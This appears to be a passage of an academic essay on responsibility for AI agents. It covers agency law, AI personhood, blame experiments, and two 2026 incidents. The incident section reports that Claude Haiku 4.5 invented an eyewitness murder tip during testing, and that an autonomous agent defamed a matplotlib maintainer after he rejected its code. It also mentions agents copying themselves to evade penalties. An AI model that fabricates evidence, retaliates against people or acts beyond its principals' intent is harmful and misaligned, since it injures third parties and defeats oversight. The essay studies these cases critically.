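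It matters less to the supplier, who had never heard of the limit. Under the common-law rule of apparent authority, a contract binds the principal if her own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent could make it. If the e-mail agent wrote from the research leader's university address and she had paid for its earlier orders, she may well have to pay for the freezer. If she had told the supplier about the limit, she probably would not. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses apparent authority and reasonable reliance in considering whom a contract binds after an AI system has negotiated it.

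Delegation also explains why her duties begin before the order. American law holds principals liable for careless selection and supervision, so a court could ask whether she picked a suitable system, stated the limit clearly and checked its first few orders. A composite theory could include the same duties, but its defenders would have to explain why the human part of the unit owes them and the AI part does not.

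The model suits long absences, since people often appoint a representative because they will be elsewhere. It can also handle subagents. If the e-mail agent hands the purchase to a second agent, we can ask whether the research leader allowed this delegation. On the composite view, the second agent would just become part of the unit.

But a person who delegates to a machine cannot hold it accountable as she could a human agent. A human buyer who ignored the limit would have wronged the research leader, and she could dismiss him or try to recover her money from him. The AI agent can commit her to a purchase, but it has no money and cannot answer to her for disobeying. So the model describes her position towards the supplier better than her relationship with the AI agent, which is still much like an instrument to her.

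*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes how Roman law handled a related problem. Slave owners could give an enslaved person a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with on the owner's behalf, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. The paper suggests a "digital peculium", meaning capital or insurance that an AI agent must have before it can trade. This would limit the research leader's loss, and the supplier would know how large an order it could safely accept. It would help the student less, because compensation would not bring back his measurements.

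The Roman example also shows that someone without full legal standing can perform acts that have legal effects for a principal. The e-mail agent could likewise bind the research leader without holding any rights or duties of its own. Delegation therefore does not require making AI systems legal persons.

### Systems with no principal

The strongest case for giving AI systems legal personhood involves systems with no principal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an AI agent that keeps running after its owner dies, pays for its own servers for years, and then harms someone. The agent has no owner who could be held responsible for the harm, and no guardian to manage its affairs for its benefit and answer for it, much as a board manages a company.

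The paper uses maritime law as a precedent. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner does not come forward to settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Similarly, a court might seize an AI agent's money or shut down its software. The paper suggests requiring AI agents to register before they trade, so that a court could also revoke their registration.

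A ship has no goals, however, so the law can proceed against it without assuming that it is even a minimal agent. The precedent supports giving courts something to act against, but it is no reason to think that an ownerless AI agent is responsible for its actions in the way a person would be.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* would deny that there is a further question here. It treats every form of personhood, including moral personhood, as a status that communities confer because it is useful. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) instead looks for conditions that a system must meet, starting with agency. The pragmatic approach lets a court act while philosophers still disagree. But legal personhood for ownerless systems would also be useful to a company that wanted to escape liability by giving up ownership of its AI agents.

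Treating an AI agent like a ship also has practical difficulties. A ship is valuable, and arresting it gives the owner a reason to come to court. An AI agent with no owner to bring to court may also have no money. The paper cites an argument by Salib and Goldstein that AI systems with property rights would have something to lose, so penalties could deter them. This works only if a system cares about keeping its property and cannot easily avoid the penalty. An AI agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, which the paper compares to a company that closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name.

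Its proposed remedies include permanent identifiers and records of which agent created which. Companies that supply the underlying models would also check a register of penalties before serving an agent. These companies are few and known, so regulators could order them to cut off a harmful AI agent without making it a legal person. Personhood would therefore mainly add a defendant and, if the agent had money, a way to compensate its victims.

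Fourie identifies a deeper problem with recognising an AI system as a legal agent. We would want to do so because people could not reliably detect or steer what it does, but such systems are also the hardest to hold to account.

### Could an AI agent answer for itself?

In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) tentatively concludes that AI systems, like corporations, might one day qualify as responsible agents in their own right under certain conditions. He compares AI systems with organised groups such as companies, courts and states, which he considers real agents because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of how they behave. If an organisation can be an agent, then agency does not require a biological body, and an electronic system could have it too.

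List also has a proposal for systems that do not qualify. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to him, he would let regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be moral or someone has agreed to take on the liability. The reply calls the demand for moral AI too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if we already have an independent reason to hold the group responsible. A hospital that agreed to take on liability for its AI agent's mistakes would have to pay for them, but, as with strict liability, this would not make it blameworthy.

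Chai and Railton also use corporations as a model. We fine companies, break them up and withdraw their licences without supposing that a company has a unified mind or moral feelings. Chai and Railton think an agent can be held accountable if it can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or break norms, and gain or lose by what happens to it. For the near future, they would hold producers or users responsible. But if a self-driving vehicle that had passed every safety test caused an accident even though its human co-pilot took due care, they suggest we might hold the AI system accountable by restricting its resources or freedom of action. They suggest it could learn from the penalty.

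Köhler would call this an accident for which nobody ought to be responsible. Learning from a penalty is also too weak a test, since a dog learns from its trainer's corrections and we do not hold it morally responsible. On Nyholm's account, responsible agents can also understand criticism. A company does this through its employees and directors, who can read a complaint and see that it is justified. An AI agent would have to understand criticism by itself, so the comparison with a company leaves out the ability we most need to know about.

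Chai and Railton point out that it is also hard to say which system we would be penalising. The software that drives a car runs partly in the cloud. Developers update it continually, and several AI agents may work within one process. If the developer replaces the model between the accident and the penalty, the new model loses its freedom for what the old one did.

They nevertheless want AI agents to become more independent in one respect. At the age of three or four, children begin to resist requests they see as harmful or unfair, and Chai and Railton think a safe AI agent needs some of the same independence. It should work with people as a collaborator "with some critical perspective", and not merely as a tool or an extension of its user. A file agent with this independence might have refused to delete the measurements until it had asked the student. That would have made it safer, but also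 less plausible to regard as part of the research leader, because it would have acted on a judgment she had not made.

### The argument from continuity

Peter Kahl rejects attempts to find responsible agency in what a system can do. In his 2026 article, which he first titled *Structural Conditions of Agency and the Misattribution of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that engineers may call a system "agentic" when it carries out tasks autonomously, but denies that such a system is an agent in the sense that matters for responsibility and authority.

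Kahl starts from the fact that an agent faces futures that exclude one another. Someone who must choose between a job abroad and caring for her father cannot have both lives, and whichever she chooses, she will be the one who judges the choice and lives with it. Kahl thinks agency is what preserves this single source of judgment across such choices. Planning and optimisation presuppose it, because a plan needs a standard for ranking outcomes, but they do not create it. He concludes that a system whose standards come from outside may optimise very well without being their author.

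Kahl earlier added systems that someone can reset or replace. The file agent fits this description. The university could run one copy that deletes the old measurements and another that keeps them, compare the results and discard the copy that did worse, so neither copy would have to bear the consequences of its choice.

By this argument, an AI agent does not become responsible just by operating autonomously for longer, because after a month of working alone it can still be pursuing standards that it had no part in setting. But whether anyone resets a system seems to matter more than whether someone could. People would still be responsible for what they did yesterday even if a surgeon could erase their memories. An AI agent that had kept its memories and commitments for years would be harder to dismiss than one that is reset every day.

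The point about outside standards also needs more support. People get most of their standards from parents, teachers and society, and we hold them responsible because they can examine these standards and sometimes reject them. If an AI agent could do that too, the origin of its standards would not distinguish it from us. Kahl could reply that current systems only appear to do so. We would then have to examine how they revise their standards, because the fact that they plan is not evidence either way.

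In a related article, Kahl argues that responsibility follows control over a system's standards, and so stays with the people who define and govern them. He therefore regards the responsibility gap as largely a misdiagnosis. His argument works well for a rule that the university wrote, but it is less convincing for a tendency that the file agent picked up in training, which nobody chose and which the developer may not know about. Matthias's learning lift raised the same problem. Kahl's argument may show that the machine is not responsible, but it does not show that some person had enough control to be responsible instead.

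Kahl's reasons also count less against legal agency than against moral agency. A legislature could make AI agents legally liable without claiming that they author their own standards, just as a court can arrest a ship without claiming that it meant to cause a collision.

### Whom people blame

Two sets of experiments on how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI system seem at first to conflict. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants blamed the AI system more once it chose how to reach its goal. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, working with an AI system made people assign more responsibility to the human.

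Carro and Lagnado recruited people in the United Kingdom and the United States to read short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In their second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first, the user tells the system to make money by hacking accounts, so the system chooses neither the goal nor the means. In the second, the user asks only for money and the system decides to hack. In the third, the system decides on its own to seek power, concludes that it needs money and hacks the accounts. Participants then rated the user and the AI system separately from 0 to 100.

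| What the AI system chose | Causal role: user | Causal role: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The means only | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Goal and means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Letting the AI system choose the means made a large difference to participants' judgments. They treated it as the main cause once it decided to break the law, even though its user had supplied the goal. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference, which is a striking result for theories that tie separate agency to having one's own ends.

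A third study, with 160 people, swapped the roles. When an AI system asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack accounts, participants gave the person about 94 points for blame and the AI about 26. An AI system that made the same decision had received 74. People blamed an AI system heavily for a harmful choice, but they blamed a human more.

The experiments on human-AI teams used a different kind of story, in which a two-member team at a bank makes a mistake with loans and it is unclear which member caused it. Some participants read about a team of two people, and others about a person working with an AI system. They divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for one particular human.

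In the first experiment, 302 people imagined they belonged to a team whose loan decisions had been discriminatory. They gave themselves an average of 47.8 points when their teammate was an AI system and 40.8 when it was a colleague. In the second, 602 people judged another employee. When the team had falsified customers' finances, the employee received about 65 points when working with AI and 51 when working with a colleague. For a harmless-looking filing error, the scores were 65 and 54.

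In the second experiment, the human's greater perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 points of the overall 12-point difference. A third experiment, with 296 people, found a similar shift and no sign that a threat to people's self-worth explained it. A fourth, with 601 people, found the shift whether participants judged themselves or someone else, and ruled out the explanation that participants saw less of a mind in the AI system.

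Both results can hold because the two groups of participants had different information. Carro and Lagnado told participants who had decided to hack the accounts. The bank stories left this open, so participants had to guess who had made the decision, and they tended to assume it was the human. In both cases, people seem to assign more responsibility to whoever they think made the choice. If so, participants should hold the AI system more responsible when a bank story makes it clear that the AI decided to falsify the figures. Neither set of experiments tested this directly.

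Carro and Lagnado compared a user with an AI system in the same story, while the team experiments compared a person who works with AI with a person who works with a colleague. "More responsibility" in the team experiments therefore means more than with a colleague, which is not always most of the responsibility. In the first experiment, people with an AI teammate still placed themselves slightly below the middle of the scale.

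Neither design can test whether people regard a human and an AI system as one agent, because participants had to rate the two separately or divide responsibility between them. They could not assign responsibility to the pair as a whole.

Such judgments also don't settle who is responsible. Carro and Lagnado describe their work as explaining how people judge, not how they should. People could agree that an AI system deserves 74 points of blame even if it couldn't understand that it was being blamed. In the team experiments, participants accepted more responsibility for an error even though nothing in the story suggested that they had caused it.

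The judgments also shift with details that should not matter. In another of Carro and Lagnado's studies, the story described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user still asked only for money. A further study added a developer who had failed to test the system's security. Ratings of the user fell again, even though this story also said the user had left the system unsupervised.

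These effects could still influence real cases, because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. A lawyer for the research leader might help her case by describing the file agent as a language model, a planning program and a deletion tool, even though the instruction she gave it on Friday was the same.

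## Two incidents under the four descriptions

The research leader and her agents are invented, so a writer can adjust the facts to suit an argument. Two real events from 2026 are a harder test. In each, an AI agent sent a false message that, as far as anyone can tell, no person had read first. One happened while the company that built the AI model was testing it, and the other involved an agent that a private individual had left to run largely by itself.

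### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) confirms that this happened during automated testing, so there was no customer. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

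According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give out personal data or submit anything "destructive", but had not banned filling in and sending forms. One of the random pages was about a killing and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description of the killer.

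Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and several other kinds of unintended action, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models.

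### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a graph-drawing software library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), he describes what happened in February 2026 after he refused code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run AI agents on their own computers.

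As Willison (2026) describes, the agent had offered a small performance improvement for a task labelled as a good first issue. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to stand behind any new code. Shambaugh explains in a second post that he had also written up this task for beginners to learn from, which took him longer than making the change himself. He closed the request. The agent then researched his past contributions and personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words that called him insecure and prejudiced and presented invented details as fact. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

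The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement, which The Shamblog reproduces, the operator says the agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When told afterwards that people had reacted badly, the operator wrote "you should act more professional". The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

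Nobody can verify this statement. One clause reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the denials before and after it suggest that a "not" is missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes the timing: the code request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them. This makes a human author unlikely, but the operator could still have typed one sentence telling the agent to retaliate. The discussion below assumes the most likely version, except where the difference matters.

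| Part of human involvement | False tip | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Anthropic set the general task, and Claude made up the specific one | The operator set the general task, which did not include an attack |
| Choosing the means | Claude, within Anthropic's list of prohibitions | The agent, guided by a file that described its personality |
| Watching | Nobody noticed the tip until Anthropic found it in the logs | The operator, occasionally, through the agent's blog and messages |
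| Stopping the system | Anthropic | The operator |
| Changing it afterwards | Anthropic | The operator and the agent could both edit the personality file |

The operator was less absent than the research leader, whose agent could not have reached her during her Saturday in the mountains. The operator's agent brought comments to the operator, who handed the decisions back to the agent.

### Which links hold

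Neither case meets the coupling condition. On Clark and Chalmers's account, the tool has to affect what a person is thinking or doing at the time, and nobody at Anthropic was thinking about the murder with Claude's help. The operator exchanged messages with the agent, but the replies were only five to ten words long, and the attack went online without the operator deciding anything about it. The agent was more closely coupled to its own files. It started each session afresh and relied on them as its memory, much as Otto relies on his notebook. This reliance does not make the operator part of the agent, even if it makes the files part of it.

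Anthropic and the operator each made a necessary contribution, which is the link Hanson relies on. There would have been no tip without Anthropic's test and no attack without the operator. But there would also have been no attack if Shambaugh had accepted the code, so excluding the victim again requires some other reason.

Hanson's argument that contributions become inseparable has more support in the second case than in the first. In the first, Anthropic could compare the tip in its logs with the instructions it had given. The operator of the matplotlib agent does not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the personality file or changed. The agent could edit the file, so we cannot tell how far a person or the machine made it combative. However, we cannot tell because a record is missing. A saved history of the file could show who wrote each line, even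 though both had worked on it.

Nyholm's link requires human goals and someone with the authority to stop or correct the machine. Anthropic and the operator both had that authority, but Anthropic used it only eventually and the operator used it weakly. Both therefore supervised more like an officer who sees a robot's results later than like a driver ready to take the wheel. The actions also served human goals only loosely. Anthropic had asked for an example task to be performed on a web page, and filing the tip was one way to do that, but no one there wanted that particular task. The attack served the operator's goal only if shaming a maintainer is a way to get code accepted, and it is hard to believe the operator wanted that kind of help.

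Neither incident meets Bratman's first condition for shared intention, that each participant intends that they do the thing together. Anthropic's staff did not intend to fill in forms with Claude, and the operator wanted "an autonomous scientific coder" that would work alone. If the operator had directed the attack, choosing the target and leaving the research and writing to the agent, the two might have shared an intention, provided that the agent's plans count as intentions.

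### Whom each description holds responsible

So the case for a composite agent rests on a necessary contribution and a weak form of supervision. Even someone who finds these sufficient would name much the same people under this description as under the other three.

| Description | False tip | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Composite agent | Anthropic's staff, as the human part of the unit, for the false statement | The operator, as the human part of the unit, for the accusations |
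| Instrument | Anthropic, as maker and user, for incomplete instructions and poor monitoring | The operator, for letting the agent publish without review and leaving it on; the suppliers, if their safeguards were inadequate |
| Mediator | Anthropic, for exposing the police to invented evidence | The operator and suppliers, for the agent's influence on readers; those who spread false claims, for their own part |
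| Separate agent | Anthropic, as principal, for a mandate that left forms open | The operator, as principal, for telling the agent to respond without asking |

Anthropic is responsible for the false tip under all four descriptions. Responsibility is unusually easy to assign here because one company built the model, wrote the instructions, ran the test and kept the logs. What the company did wrong depends on the description. If Anthropic's staff and Claude were one agent, that agent gave the police false evidence. But lying requires an intention to deceive, and there is no sign that anyone at the company had one.

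Köhler's norms for instruments lead to a more accurate charge. A model that performs example tasks on random web pages will sooner or later reach a form, and some forms go to people who have to take the answers seriously. Anthropic could have seen that it needed a rule about forms without foreseeing a murder tip. It also should have notified the police much earlier. The tip did little damage because it ended up as spam, not because of any precaution Anthropic took, so the small impact is poor evidence that the company took enough care.

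Someone who treats Claude as a separate agent has to ask whether it exceeded its mandate. It was allowed to submit forms, but perhaps not this one, since a false witness statement could count as "destructive". A human assistant would have known not to invent evidence even if the instructions didn't mention it, and we would blame one who did. If Claude is only a minimal agent, we can't blame it in that way, and we have to look again at the responsibility of the company that wrote an ambiguous mandate.

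For the attack, all four descriptions start with the operator. The operator's defence is that nobody ordered the post or checked it, which is a good answer to a charge of malice but comes close to admitting negligence. The operator had given the agent a public blog, told it not to ask before responding, and let it publish whatever it wrote. The six days after the attack are even easier to judge, because by then the operator knew that people had complained.

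Under the instrument description, the suppliers also matter, though it is hard to say what each of them owed. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked for it on their websites. If that is right, it matters which model wrote this piece and what safeguards its maker had provided, but the switching makes both harder to establish.

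Mediation explains more about the attack than about the tip, which no investigator read. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations he had never given, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. The site is responsible for that mistake, and we would miss this if we asked only how the agent was related to its operator.

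The agent also influenced what its operator knew. The operator had told it to blog about its work so that they could read the posts instead of receiving messages, and they learned of the bad reaction from the agent that had caused it. Telling the agent to be more professional may have seemed enough to someone who had heard only about "negative feedback". This helps explain why the operator did so little afterwards, but, as with the deleted measurements, it does not explain why the agent wrote the attack.

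Of the two incidents, the attack also better supports describing the AI as a separate agent. The matplotlib agent chose a target, collected material, defended itself and then apologised, which resembles what Nyholm expects of a responsible agent. But it left the attack online, so the apology is weak evidence that it understood the complaint. The operator also kept switching models, so the model that apologised may not have written the attack, and it is unclear what would be accepting the blame.

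If we treat the system as a minimal agent acting for a principal, its mandate was contradictory. The instructions in its personality file were, in cruder words, not to be unpleasant but also to call things out and push back. A principal who issues such a mandate has little basis for claiming that the agent exceeded it. If the agent had added some of the combative lines itself, the operator would be answerable for letting it rewrite its own mandate and for not checking the result.

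Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a person steered the agent or it acted on its own, because either way personalised harassment has become easy and hard to trace. This is a fair point about the danger to the public but less convincing about blame. The operator is responsible in both cases, but for a deliberate attack if they steered the agent and for carelessness if it acted on its own. We can't determine which happened from any of the four descriptions. We would need a full record of the operator's messages, and outsiders have seen only what the agent did on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code.

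The agreement about the operator also has limited practical value, because nobody can hold the operator to account while they remain anonymous. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid starting a witch hunt. The case differs from Matthias's responsibility gap because someone appears to have had enough knowledge and control to be responsible, at least for leaving the agent running.

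### The same messages with a suggestion tool

Suppose a person had started filling in the Philadelphia form with a tool that suggests the next few words. She writes that she may have information, accepts a suggestion that she saw someone matching the description, and submits the tip. She and the tool are now closely coupled, since each suggestion affects what she writes next. She also supervises it as a driver would, because she can reject any phrase before the police see it. The tool's contribution may no longer be necessary, as she could easily have finished the sentence herself. She and the tool still have no shared intention, because the tool has no plan that includes her.

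Under all four descriptions, she is responsible for lying. That charge did not fit Anthropic's staff, but it fits her because she knew the statement was false when she sent it. Someone who regards the tool as a mediator might add that its designer should not have let it offer invented evidence on a form for witnesses, especially if the suggestion gave her the idea of claiming to have seen someone. The separate-agent description adds almost nothing, because the tool did not send the statement.

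If the operator had written the attack on Shambaugh in this way, the accusations might have been identical. But the operator would have read each one before publishing it, and could not have told Shambaugh that they never reviewed the post.
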